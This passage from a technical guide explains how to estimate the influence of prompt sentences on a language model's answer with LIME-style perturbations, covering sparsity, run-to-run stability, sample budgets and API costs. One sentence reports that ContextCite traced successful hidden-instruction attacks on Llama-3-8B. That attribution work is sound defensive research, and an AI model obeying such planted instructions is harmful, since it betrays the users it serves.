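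They tested this in a simulation with 12 features, two of which mattered, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They used three methods to identify the two features from the same data. An exhaustive search, which fitted a separate regression to each of the 66 possible pairs, needed the fewest queries. LASSO needed more, and least squares needed the most. The shop could also run an exhaustive search, since 20 sentences form only 1,140 groups of three and refitting requires no further queries. However, the shop would have to know in advance that three sentences matter.

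Even a perfect method would hardly reduce the number of perturbations needed to find the weakest sentence. Suppose the shop already knew the other two sentences and all three effect sizes, and only had to find which of the remaining 18 sentences has the effect of 0.06. This requires log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits. If the noise is normally distributed, one answer provides at most ½ log₂(1 + 0.06²/(4 × 0.2²)), or about 0.016 bits. Finding the sentence reliably would therefore take about 260 perturbations, almost the same as the 266 at which LASSO's threshold falls to 0.06.

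These calculations assume that the effects of individual features add together. When Karakaya and Ercetin added interactions between pairs of features and used fewer queries than features, both LASSO and ridge still made errors even though the scores had no noise.

### When the penalty does not change with the budget

LASSO produces sparser maps from smaller samples only if someone raises the penalty. If the shop left alpha at 0.01, the threshold would stay at 0.04 however many answers it bought. With 25 perturbations, the standard error of each effect is 0.08, so the estimated effects of most irrelevant sentences would exceed the threshold. The table gives the average number of sentences with a weight on the map, again with the masks treated as uncorrelated.

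| Regression | 25 perturbations | 100 perturbations | 400 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ridge, ten sentences displayed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| LASSO, alpha fixed at 0.01 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| LASSO, penalty matched to the noise | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

With a fixed penalty, fewer perturbations make the map less sparse.

Another option is cross-validation, which Rezaee and colleagues used for their sentence-level LIME. It fits the regression to part of the data at many penalty strengths and keeps the strength whose fit best predicts the rest. Since a few small, spurious weights barely worsen the predictions, cross-validation tends to select a weaker penalty than the threshold above, which leaves more irrelevant sentences in the map. With 25 answers, the choice of penalty is noisy, so the map's length can vary considerably between runs. If the shop has measured its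 noise by sending the same prompt repeatedly, it can calculate the penalty directly.

### Few important features or too few answers

A map can be sparse because few features matter or because there were too few perturbations to detect all the ones that do. Suppose the shop explains three 20-sentence prompts using 25 perturbations and a matched penalty.

| Sentences that affect the score | Combined effect of the sentences other than the refund rule | Chance that only the refund rule appears |
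|---|---|---|
| The refund rule (0.40) | 0 | 76% |
| The refund rule (0.40) and two others (0.15 and 0.06) | 0.21 | 53% |
| The refund rule (0.40) and ten others (0.05 each) | 0.50 | 61% |

For all three prompts, the most likely map highlights the refund rule at about 0.20 and leaves everything else blank. In the prompt with ten weak sentences, the sentences left blank have a larger combined effect than the highlighted one.

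The surrogate's errors don't help distinguish these prompts, because the undetected sentences would raise the error variance by only about 16% in the second and third prompts, and a variance estimate from 25 scores is typically off by nearly 30%. The shop could instead print the threshold next to the map. "No other sentence had an estimated effect above 0.20" accurately describes all three results, including the second and third, where it would be false to say that no other sentence matters.

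Deleting the blank sentences together is a more direct check, because their effects add up while the noise in an answer stays the same. With four answers to the full prompt and four to the shortened one, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14. This is small enough to detect a combined effect of 0.50 but not one of 0.21, which would take about 16 answers to each prompt. The check can miss effects in opposite directions, because they cancel out. Deleting all 19 sentences would also remove the customer's request, so the shop should delete them in a few batches.

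Adding perturbations will not always produce nonzero weights in the blank parts of the map. Those weights may be zero because a narrow kernel let the penalty dominate the fit, or because the score was too coarse to change when the input was perturbed.

### Sentences that no mask removes

A sentence can also have a weight of zero because the shop never tested leaving it out. If every mask keeps a sentence, its column in the data contains only ones. The regression then cannot separate the sentence's effect from the baseline, which also contributes to every prediction. LASSO and ridge regression usually penalise the weights but not the baseline, so both give the sentence a weight of exactly zero, even if the whole answer depends on it.

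This almost never happens with half-and-half masks, but it is common when the removal rate is low and there are few perturbations. If the shop removes each sentence with 10% probability and sends 25 perturbations, there is a 77% chance that at least one sentence is never removed. At 20% removal, the chance is about 7%. With 400 words as features, 5% removal and 50 perturbations, about 31 words would never be removed.

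The shop can avoid this by planning the removals. To remove 20% of the sentences in each perturbation, it can shuffle the 20 sentences, divide them into five groups of four, and remove a different group in each of five perturbations. Repeating this five times with new shuffles gives 25 perturbations and removes every sentence exactly five times. If the masks have already been drawn at random, the shop should count how often each sentence is removed before paying for answers, and mark untested sentences differently from those with a measured effect near zero.

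### ContextCite: 98 sentences and 32 perturbations

The best evidence for small budgets comes from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*. Their method is a version of LIME for finding which parts of a supplied text led a model to make a particular statement. It works as follows:

1. Keep the model's original response fixed and choose a statement in it to explain.
2. Split the supplied text into sentences and draw masks that keep each one with 50% probability. The user's question always stays in the prompt.
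3. For each mask, calculate the probability that the model would write the chosen statement after reading the shortened text. The model doesn't have to generate a new answer.
4. Convert each probability to log-odds, which suit a linear surrogate better.
5. Fit a LASSO regression that gives every mask equal weight. Its weights are the explanation.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. With only 32 perturbations, ContextCite found two sentences that were mainly responsible for the answer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted the results for random masks, the points formed four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present. Removing both lowered the log-odds of the answer by nearly the sum of their separate effects. This example is close to the ideal case for LASSO because it has few important features,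 additive effects and no sampling noise.

To check whether such sparsity is common in news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles, they removed one sentence at a time and counted it as relevant if the statement's probability changed by a factor of at least two. Usually only a few sentences were relevant, even in long texts, although this method misses facts that appear twice. LASSO needed far fewer perturbations than least squares to predict the log-odds accurately on perturbations kept out of the regression. They explain this with a theorem under which the number of perturbations required grows in proportion to k log d for half-and-half masks.

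The main tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, another small open model, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The texts averaged 32 sentences for news articles, 42 for questions that combine several documents, and 166 for questions about whole Wikipedia articles. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran ContextCite with 32, 64, 128 and 256 perturbations and measured two things:

- how far the log-probability of the statement fell after they removed the one, three or five sentences with the largest weights;
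- how well the weights ranked the effects of removing random sets of sentences.

With 32 perturbations, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on the model's attention, gradients, similarity of meaning, and removing one sentence at a time. More perturbations improved it further. It cannot beat one-at-a-time removal at finding the most influential sentence, because the test uses that same removal to identify the sentence, but it needs far fewer queries on long texts. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B, also with 32 perturbations, gave similar results.

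ContextCite also found malicious instructions that the researchers had hidden in the text, giving them the largest weight in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. This case is easy to handle with few perturbations because one sentence has a very strong effect.

### Why 32 perturbations may not be enough elsewhere

ContextCite uses the probability of a fixed response, so it only works with a service that scores text the user supplies. A score based on newly generated text reintroduces the sampling noise. If the shop's prompt had 98 sentences and the same noise as before, the threshold with 32 perturbations would be about 0.21, and only the refund rule would be likely to appear in the map.

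Cohen-Wang and colleagues also kept alpha at 0.01 for every perturbation count. A fixed alpha is reasonable without sampling noise, but the strength of its effect can vary between statements. In a news summary, the largest weight was 34.3, so the penalty was negligible. In an answer about an Australian politician's party, the largest weight was only 0.039 and the third largest was zero. Perhaps the model could name the party almost as well without the text.

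ContextCite was less accurate with words as features. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words, and that words interact more than sentences do. They also expect a linear surrogate to fail when several sentences contain the same information, and recommend checking the surrogate on a few perturbations left out of the regression. *TracLLM* (2025) reports that LIME and ContextCite fall short of the best achievable performance when tracing answers back to passages in long prompts.

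Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, object that surrogate methods have no formal guarantee of accuracy for modern models. The k log d theorem assumes a sparse linear relationship, which real prompts may not have. Their method estimates the effect of removing each token, with a guaranteed limit on its error if the model responds smoothly enough to partial removal. For a given error, the number of model evaluations stops growing with prompt length once the prompt is long. But each evaluation requires derivatives from inside the model, which a text API does not provide.

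Simpler methods can also compete at small budgets. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel used the shortcuts in AttriBoT to match ContextCite's accuracy with far less computation. They measured accuracy as agreement with exact one-at-a-time removal, which favours their approach because ContextCite estimates the average effect of a sentence when about half of the others are missing. AttriBoT also needs the probability of a fixed response.

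*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses the results so far to choose each new set of passages, instead of drawing all the sets at random. It reports up to 30% fewer queries with equal or better explanations, but its score also depends on log-probabilities.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), a follow-up by two of ContextCite's developers and a new co-author, introduces AT2, a method that explains new answers without new perturbations. It uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it writes. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and only some are useful for explanations. AT2 learns how much to rely on each head from 2,000 training examples with 32 perturbations each, or 64,000 runs of the model in total.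 After that, explaining a new answer takes less than half as long as running the model once on the prompt. AT2 performed about as well as a separate surrogate built from many perturbations of each prompt, and it also worked on kinds of text that were not in its training data. However, it needs the attention weights, so it can't explain a model available only through a text API.

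## How many perturbations a stable map needs

ContextCite could work with 32 perturbations because its scores had no sampling noise. The shop's scores are noisy, so a second run on the same prompt would give every sentence a somewhat different weight. How much the weights differ depends mainly on the number of answers, and the shop can estimate this before paying for a full run.

The calculations below again assume that each perturbation removes each sentence with 50% probability and that all perturbations have the same closeness weight. The surrogate is a least-squares fit unless the text mentions a penalty.

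### Why two runs disagree

The model's answers vary even when the masks stay the same. In the shop's original example, where the sentences' effects add up, this noise is the only reason two least-squares fits differ. If the model always gave the same score for the same prompt, any set of masks that can separate the effects of the 20 sentences would give exactly the same weights.

New masks also change the weights when sentences interact. For the prompt with two copies of the refund rule, the best linear surrogate is off by 0.25 for every mask. Its prediction is too low when one copy is present and too high when both or neither are. These errors act like noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, and they affect the weights differently with each new set of masks. If the answers also vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the combined standard deviation is √(0.2² + 0.25²), or 0.32.

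Feature selection then turns small differences in weights between runs into different lists of features. If LIME displays ten sentences, one with a weight of 0.031 may appear while another with 0.030 does not, and the next run may reverse them. Zhou and colleagues show this with a noise-free linear model whose three features have true weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.7. With 1,000 samples per run, LASSO picked the second and third features in the wrong order in about 20% of runs. Least squares would have recovered all three weights exactly, but LASSO's penalty leaves part of the first feature's effect in the surrogate's errors, which obscures the small difference between the other two.

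### The standard error of a weight

The typical random error of a least-squares weight is approximately

standard error ≈ 2σ / √(n − d − 1)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, including any error from interactions. The simpler formula used for the LASSO threshold, 2σ/√n, is too optimistic when n is close to d. The regression has to fit d weights and a baseline, which leaves only n − d − 1 answers to average out the noise.

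| Perturbations | Standard error of each weight | Typical difference between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.064 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Increasing the number of perturbations from 25 to 100 cuts the error by more than three-quarters, because 25 perturbations provide only four more answers than the 21 numbers being fitted. Even with 100 perturbations, the weight of a single sentence typically differs between runs by more than 0.06, the full effect of one instruction.

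By a common standard, an effect should be at least two standard errors from zero. For the instruction, the standard error must then be at most 0.03, which gives n = (0.4 / 0.03)² + 21, or about 200 perturbations. The remark about the parcel needs about 50 and the refund rule about 25.

These counts are minimums. With 200 perturbations, two standard errors equal 0.06, and the instruction's estimated weight is as likely to fall below that threshold as above it, so it exceeds the threshold in only about half of all runs. Exceeding two standard errors in 90% of runs takes about 500 perturbations.

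### How the number grows with the features

Suppose the prompt has 200 features instead of 20, and one of them still has an effect of 0.06. The calculation becomes 178 + 201, or about 380 perturbations. The 178 are needed because of noise, however many features there are. The other 201 are needed because the regression has to fit a coefficient for each feature, plus an intercept.

Two standard errors is too lenient for so many features, however. If 197 of them are irrelevant, about nine will pass by chance, compared with fewer than one of the 17 irrelevant sentences in the shop's prompt. The standard behind the LASSO threshold, √(2 ln d) standard errors, is stricter.

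| Features | Least squares, two standard errors | Least squares, stricter standard | LASSO, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 290 | 270 |
| 200 | 380 | 670 | 470 |
| 2,000 | 2,180 | 2,680 | 680 |

LASSO offers little advantage with 20 features but needs only a quarter as many perturbations with 2,000. This slower, logarithmic growth depends on several conditions:

- Only a few features matter, and the effects of the others are too small to add up to much.
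- The effects are close to additive, because LASSO treats interactions as noise.
- The masks vary the features independently.
- The weakest effect of interest exceeds the threshold, and the penalty matches the noise.

Splitting a sentence into words often breaks the first two conditions. It also makes each effect smaller, and halving an effect quadruples the number of perturbations needed to distinguish it from noise.

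Experiments with images show that explanations become less stable as the number of features grows. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a classifier of scanned documents using half-and-half masks and a regression without a penalty. Their features were the blocks of text on the page plus the cells of a grid covering the rest. As the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 30 × 10 cells, the average rank correlation between runs fell from 0.84 to 0.62.

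Zhou and colleagues, using 1,000 samples per run, found a larger contrast between two medical datasets. Their breast cancer data had 30 features, and the top-five lists from different runs had an average Jaccard index of 0.80. Their sepsis data had 600 features (25 measurements at 24 time points), and the average index was 0.34. The models also differed, so the feature count may not explain the whole gap.

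### Measuring agreement between runs

The simplest measure compares the k features with the largest weights in each run. The Jaccard index divides the number of features in both lists by the number in either. If two top-three lists share two sentences, the index is 2/4, or 0.5.

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two measures. One of them, the Variables Stability Index, divides the number of shared features by the length of the list and averages this over all pairs of runs. The same two lists would score 2/3, or 67%, so this index is not interchangeable with the Jaccard index. With 400 perturbations, the shop's top-three lists would average about 0.8 on the Jaccard index and 87% on the Variables Stability Index.

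Their second measure, the Coefficients Stability Index, puts a 95% confidence interval around each weight and counts how often the intervals from two runs overlap. Wide intervals overlap easily, so a high value does not mean that the weights are precise. If the intervals are accurate, two of them overlap about 99% of the time whether the shop buys 100 perturbations or 10,000. A low value is a warning that something is wrong with the fit.

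Rank correlation compares the order of all the features. Spearman's version is 1 when the orders are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. The measure can make a good map look unstable if most features are irrelevant. If the shop bought enough perturbations for every run to put the three important sentences in the right order at the top, the other 17 would still have tiny weights in a random order, which would lower the correlation.

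| Measure | Average between two such runs |
|---|---|
| Jaccard index, top three | 1 |
| Jaccard index, top ten | 0.42 |
| Variables Stability Index, top ten | 59% |
| Spearman's rank correlation, all 20 | 0.39 |

More perturbations would not improve the last three figures. The shop should compare only the sentences whose weights clearly exceed the noise, or compare the weights directly.

Rank-biased overlap reduces this problem by giving more weight to the top of the list. For every length k, it calculates Aₖ, the share of the first k features that two lists have in common, and combines these shares as (1 − p) Σₖ pᵏ⁻¹ Aₖ. A smaller p puts more weight on the top. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, prefer it to the Jaccard index, which ignores order, and to ordinary rank correlation, which treats a swap at the bottom like one at the top.

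One study compared LIME explanations made with 1,000 to 7,000 samples against one made with the default of 5,000. The average similarity was 84% for symptom descriptions averaging 29 tokens, but only 71.5% for film reviews averaging 230 tokens. Each explanation used a new random set of samples, so these figures include ordinary differences between runs. With fewer than about 4,000 samples, small changes in the count produced quite different explanations for the reviews.

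Another approach measures how far down the ranking of features the order stays stable. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) run an explanation method 50 times and estimate the distribution of each feature's weight. They then calculate a distance between pairs of distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top-ranked features whose distributions are all at least a chosen distance from one another.

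For two normal distributions with the same spread, the distance is (2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z), where z is the gap between the average weights divided by twice their standard error, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With a required distance of 0.9, the shop's k would be 1 with 25 perturbations, 2 with 100 and 4 with 400. The fourth sentence is irrelevant, but it ranks reliably below the other three. A k of 1 is uninformative, because a list of one feature has no pairs to compare. The definition also ignores the feature just below the list, so k is 2 with 100 perturbations even though the instruction would overtake the remark in about 8% of runs.

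Fifty runs of 100 perturbations would take 5,000 answers. The shop can get much of the same information from the standard error of a single run, and pooling the 5,000 answers would produce a far more precise map.

### S-LIME: sampling until the order settles

S-LIME, the method of Zhou and colleagues, decides during the run whether it has enough samples. They developed it after finding that LIME consistently chose only three of its five features over 100 runs. It works as follows:

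1. Start with a modest number of perturbations and begin a LASSO fit, which adds features one at a time.
2. Before adding a feature, find the two candidates that correlate most strongly with the surrogate's current errors.
3. Test whether the stronger candidate would probably still be ahead in a new sample of the same size.
4. If it would, add it and continue. If the test is inconclusive, increase the number of perturbations and start again.

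The test also estimates how many perturbations to use next. If n perturbations give a test statistic of Z and the chosen confidence level requires Z*, the new count is n(Z*/Z)². For example, if the shop has 100 answers, a statistic of 0.8 and a required value of 1.645, it would need about 420 answers, or 320 more if it keeps the first 100. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm draws a new sample each time, but they note that it could reuse the old one. Reuse makes sense when each answer costs money, although repeated tests on growing data make it more likely that one passes by chance.

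On one breast cancer case, the average Jaccard index for the top feature rose from 0.61 with LIME to 1 with S-LIME. For the top five, it rose from 0.59 to 0.85, with S-LIME limited to 10,000 samples. The sepsis model needed a limit of 100,000. LIME used only 1,000 samples in these comparisons, so the larger samples probably account for much of the improvement.

S-LIME can waste a large budget if the user asks for too many features. Only three of the shop's sentences matter, and the other 17 have no effect. If the shop asks for five features, S-LIME must choose the fourth and fifth from those 17. More samples can't establish a ranking among them, because their effects are equal, so S-LIME would usually keep sampling until it reached its limit.

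### BayesLIME: an interval for each weight

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduces BayesLIME, which gives each weight a credible interval, a range that should contain the weight with a stated probability. With the same kernel and ridge penalty, BayesLIME's central estimates are the same as LIME's, so the intervals need no extra queries.

In one of their examples, a model predicts whether a criminal defendant will be arrested again. With 100 perturbations, the intervals overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important, but with 2,000 the defendant's sex clearly ranked first. Plain LIME would have shown a ranking in both cases, with no sign that the first was unreliable.

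Slack and colleagues checked the intervals by calculating them from 100 perturbations and comparing them with weights calculated from 10,000. The 95% intervals contained the 10,000-perturbation weight in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the dataset. The tests used tables and images rather than text. They show that the intervals predict the weights LIME would produce with many more perturbations, but those weights can still describe a model with strong interactions poorly.

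BayesLIME also estimates the total number of perturbations that an interval of a given width requires:

n ≈ 4s² / (π̄ (W/z)²)

Here s² is the surrogate's average squared error, weighted by closeness, and π̄ is the average closeness weight. W is half the interval's width, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. When every closeness weight is 1, the formula corresponds to a standard error of 2σ/√n. For an interval of ±0.06, the shop would need about 170 perturbations.

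The formula leaves out the feature count, so it would also give about 170 for a prompt with 200 features, which is too few for least squares to separate them. A small pilot run can also make the result too low. If the shop estimates s² from 50 answers, the 21 fitted numbers absorb part of the noise, so s² comes out at about 0.023 instead of 0.04, and the formula gives only about 100 perturbations. The shop can correct for both problems by dividing the pilot's total squared error by n − d − 1 instead of n, and adding d + 1 to the formula's result.

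A pilot is still worthwhile, because the required number of perturbations can vary greatly. For images of the handwritten digit 4, Slack and colleagues' estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the lowest level of certainty they tried, and up to 20,000 at higher levels. When they used the estimated number, the intervals had about the intended width.

Slack and colleagues also favour perturbations for which the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain. On photographs of French bulldogs, the explanations stabilised within a couple of hundred queries, compared with more than 1,000 for random sampling. With a linear surrogate, the ranking of candidate masks by uncertainty depends only on the masks already used, not on the model's outputs, so the shop could choose all its masks before querying the model.

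### Green LIME: planning the masks

Optimal experimental design is meant for this kind of planning, and Stadler and colleagues use it in Green LIME. They choose a D-optimal design, the set of points that minimises the determinant of the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. In effect, this makes the joint uncertainty about all the weights as small as possible.

Stadler and colleagues tested Green LIME on a curve with one input variable, at 11 points, with ten samples per explanation and 100 runs at each point. Its line fitted the curve better than LIME's at ten of the points and clearly worse at the remaining one, which lies at the edge of the data. The planned samples also made the slope vary less between runs. They suggest applying the method to masks of zeros and ones but have not tested it on them.

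If the masks have equal weights, a Plackett–Burman design, a type of plan from the 1940s, would use 24 masks for the shop. Each sentence would be absent from exactly 12, and for every pair of sentences, each of the four combinations of present and absent would occur six times. The standard error would be 2σ/√24, or 0.08, compared with about 0.23 for 24 random masks.

Matching that precision would take about 45 random masks. The saving is always about d + 1 perturbations, which is a large share of 45 but a negligible share of 1,000.

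With such a small design, if two sentences interact, part of their joint effect can end up in the weights of unrelated sentences, and reusing the design would repeat the error in every run. The shop can prevent this for interactions between pairs by adding the opposite of each mask, which keeps the sentences the original removed and removes the ones it kept. This doubles the number of perturbations to 48 and lowers the standard error to 0.06.

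### Small edits to the prompt

Researchers also use "stability" for how little an explanation changes when someone slightly edits the input. Such a change may be correct, because the model may rely on other parts of the edited prompt, whereas any difference between two runs on the same prompt is an error in the procedure.

Burger and colleagues looked for harmless edits that change LIME's explanation as much as possible. Their algorithm replaces words with similar ones, leaves the most important words alone, and keeps the classifier's prediction the same. In one example, it changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" in a description of symptoms. The diagnosis stayed the same, but "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh place in the explanation.

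They also measured what happened without any edits. The results for film reviews and the classifier BERT, with 4,500 samples per explanation, were:

| Change between explanations | Share of the top five words that stayed in the top five |
|---|---|
| None; LIME run again | 83% |
| Randomly chosen word replacements | 80% |
| Replacements chosen to change the explanation | 72% |

More than half of the turnover after the deliberate edits would have been expected from just rerunning LIME. Burger and colleagues criticise an earlier study for using only 500 samples, which made LIME look far more sensitive to edits than it was.

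The shop would face the same problem if it reworded its prompt and compared the two maps. With 100 perturbations per map, a change of 0.10 in a sentence's weight is only about 1.6 times the typical difference between runs. With 400, the same change is about 3.4 times the typical difference, which makes it much harder to attribute to chance.

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, a 2026 study from the software company Workday, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed most of this noise by using leave-one-out, which has no random masks, and setting the language models' temperature to zero. They then introduced typing errors, deleted or shuffled words, and rephrased the texts, and counted how often the most important word changed.

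Across 64,800 cases, the explanation changed 47% of the time for two small classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, even though they almost always kept the same label. The rate was about 15% for language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 8% for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Zhang and colleagues report that auditors objected when correcting a typo changed the stated reason for a risk warning.

Tied scores could explain part of the larger models' advantage. If a model is so certain of its label that no deletion changes the recorded probability, every word scores zero. The study breaks ties by choosing the leftmost word, so the same word could win before and after an edit without having any influence. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the advantage remained when the label stayed the same, but this does not rule out ties.

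In a comparison on 180 cases with BERT, the top word changed in 74% of cases with LIME and 59% with leave-one-out. LIME's random masks may account for some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues warn that a stable explanation can still mislead, and Visani and colleagues make the same point about explanations that agree between runs.

### Why a fixed seed does not improve the map

With a fixed random seed and a model whose scores repeat exactly, every run produces the same map, even with very few perturbations. But that map is only one of many that the procedure could have produced with other seeds. If the seed's masks happen to give an irrelevant word a large weight, every run will repeat the error. Two such runs have a Jaccard index of 1 whatever the perturbation count, so the index does not measure the size of the error.

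Methods that avoid random sampling get perfect agreement in a similar way. *ITL-LIME* (2025) describes a method that fits the surrogate to real examples instead of random perturbations. Its explanations agreed completely between runs on every dataset. In one test, the Jaccard index was 0.79 for LIME and 0.97 for S-LIME. D-LIME, an older method that also uses real examples, agreed completely too. Such a method would give the same explanation on every run even if its surrogate fitted badly, so its accuracy needs separate evidence.

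For a paid language model, repeated runs with a fixed seed show the noise in the answers but not the error from interactions, which is nearly the same in every run. With 100 perturbations of the prompt that has two copies of the refund rule, the standard error is about 0.07, but estimating it from runs with a fixed seed would give about 0.045.

Reusing the same masks helps when the shop compares two versions of a prompt, because errors from interactions that both versions share largely cancel out. The shop needs new masks as well as new answers to find out how much a single map could have differed.

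## What an explanation costs and how to spend a fixed budget

Finding the weakest of the shop's three influential sentences takes a few hundred perturbations. Those queries can cost from a few cents to more than 20 dollars, depending on the model and on how much it writes before it replies.

### The cost formula

Providers charge by the token, with one price for the text a customer sends and a higher one for the text the model writes. An explanation with n perturbations and r answers to each costs

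n × r × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + the price of the original call

where the token counts are averages per query. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a token is roughly 0.75 English words, so the shop's 400-word prompt has about 533 tokens. If each mask removes half of the sentences, a perturbation averages 267. Suppose that the assistant's replies average 75 words, or 100 tokens.

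Claude Fable 5.2, one of the leading models, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). OpenAI charges the same for its rival GPT-6.2 Astra (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). One perturbation on Fable 5.2 uses 267 input tokens and 100 output tokens, so the shop pays 267 × $0.000008 + 100 × $0.00004, or $0.0061.

At the cheap end, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* gives prices of $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna. Both prices are exactly one eightieth of Fable's, so the total bill is too. The table assumes one answer per perturbation.

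| Perturbations | Fable 5.2, reply only | Fable 5.2, plus 1,000 reasoning tokens | Haiku 5.5, reply only | Haiku 5.5, plus 1,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $0.16 | $1.20 | $0.002 | $0.015 |
| 100 | $0.62 | $4.66 | $0.008 | $0.058 |
| 400 | $2.46 | $18.50 | $0.031 | $0.23 |
| 1,000 | $6.14 | $46.18 | $0.077 | $0.58 |

Removing 20% of the sentences instead of 50% leaves longer prompts, which adds about 21% to the reply-only bill. Halving the standard error of the weights roughly quadruples the cost.

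Most of these sums are small for a single refusal, but they add up when the shop wants to explain many answers. Explaining 1,000 refusals at 400 perturbations each would cost about $2,460 on Fable 5.2 without reasoning. With that many prompts, a trained interpreter like that of Rezaee and colleagues can be cheaper. It takes 20,000 queries up front, as many as 20 explanations of 1,000 perturbations each.

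### Reasoning tokens

Providers bill reasoning as output, even when the customer never sees it. If the assistant writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its 100-token reply, each perturbation on Fable 5.2 costs $0.046 instead of $0.006. One dollar then buys about 21 perturbations, barely enough for a least-squares fit with a baseline and 20 weights.

The amount of reasoning depends on the effort setting. Willison's request for GPT-6.2 Astra to draw a pelican on a bicycle cost 11.55 cents at high effort, 17.70 cents at extra-high and 88.71 cents at maximum. At $40 per million tokens, 88.71 cents pays for about 22,000 tokens of output. A refund reply needs far less text than a drawing, but the cost of an explanation could rise by a similar factor between settings.

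Lowering the reasoning effort saves money, but the map then describes a different configuration, as it does when reasoning is switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists "low" as that model's minimum effort, so some of the cost is unavoidable.

The length of the reasoning also varies between perturbations, and it may be longer when gaps make the prompt confusing. The shop can send 20 perturbations first, average the token counts the API reports with each response, and put those averages into the formula.

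### Batches and short answers

A batch service accepts many requests at once and returns the answers later. Anthropic takes 50% off both input and output tokens for batches, and OpenAI also has half-price rates. Explanations are rarely needed immediately, so batching is the easiest way to save money. It reduces the cost of 1,000 perturbations on Fable 5.2 from $6.14 to $3.07.

Batches suit methods that draw all their masks in advance. MExGen, which splits the strongest sentences after a first round, would need one batch per round. S-LIME could need many batches, because it decides after each set of answers whether to request more.

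Output accounts for about 65% of the reply-only bill on Fable 5.2, so shortening answers saves more than shortening prompts. The shop could roughly halve the cost of each perturbation by limiting output to 20 tokens. The API would cut the reply off mid-sentence, and the shop would compare it with the first 20 tokens of the original answer. This works if the assistant usually states its decision at the start. If replies begin with an apology and a summary of the request, the score would mostly measure changes in the apology.

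A limit is riskier with a reasoning model because on many APIs it also covers the reasoning. The model can then reach the limit before it writes any visible reply, and the shop pays for the call but has no answer to score.

Asking for brevity in the prompt avoids cut-off replies but changes the task. In their experiments with written answers, Liu and colleagues told the models to answer within ten words and warned of a penalty for long answers. That makes sense for short factual questions, but for the shop it could remove the explanation of the refusal, and the score would no longer reflect a change of reason.

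### Why removing early text defeats caching

A language model's internal calculations for each token don't depend on later tokens, so providers can store the calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins in exactly the same way. Fable 5.2 charges $0.20 per million tokens for text read from this cache, one fortieth of the normal input price. Storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price.

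A cached prompt can be reused only up to the first difference. If a mask removes the second sentence, the model must process the 18 sentences after it again, because the text before them has changed. With half-and-half masks, the chance that the first k sentences all survive is 1/2ᵏ. Adding these chances over all k gives an average of about one unaltered sentence at the start. With 20% removal, the average is about four. Providers have also tended to require a minimum length for caching, which a prompt of 533 tokens may not reach.

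Caching helps much more when a long part of the prompt stays fixed and comes first. Suppose the shop's prompt also contains a 6,000-word product manual (about 8,000 tokens), which every perturbation keeps. If the manual comes before the 20 sentences, 100 perturbations cost about $0.85, including the cost of storing it. If it comes after them, they cost about $7.01, because almost every mask changes something before the manual.

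Moving the manual to the front just for the explanation would change the prompt being explained, and models can respond differently to the same text in a different position. Putting fixed material first when designing the assistant would be better, and also makes its everyday calls cheaper.

### Removing each sentence once

Leave-one-out takes d + 1 calls, one with the full prompt and one for each feature removed. For the shop, that is 21 calls, which cost $0.17 in total on Fable 5.2, about the same as LIME with 25 perturbations.

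If the score has no noise, those 21 calls measure the effect of each deletion exactly. Paying for hundreds of random masks would then be worthwhile only to learn how each sentence affects the score when others are also missing.

With noisy answers, leave-one-out needs many repeats. Each answer provides information about only one sentence, whereas an answer to a half-and-half mask contributes to all 20 weights. The difference can be calculated. Suppose the shop buys m answers for each shortened prompt and m₀ answers to the full prompt. The variance of each measured effect is

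σ²/m + σ²/m₀

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers' scores. Every comparison uses the full prompt, so it deserves more answers than any single shortened prompt. The best ratio is m₀ = m√d. With N calls in total, the standard error is then σ(√d + 1)/√N.

With leave-one-out, the shop would use 400 calls to buy about 16 answers without each sentence and 80 answers to the full prompt. Each effect would have a standard error of 0.055. Using the same 400 calls on random masks would reduce it to 0.021 if the effects are additive. Leave-one-out would need about 2,800 calls to match that, and its disadvantage grows with the number of features.

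Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives a similar estimate for Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of other features. Computing them takes at least a couple of hundred calls, and more if the model's output varies a lot.

### New masks or repeated answers

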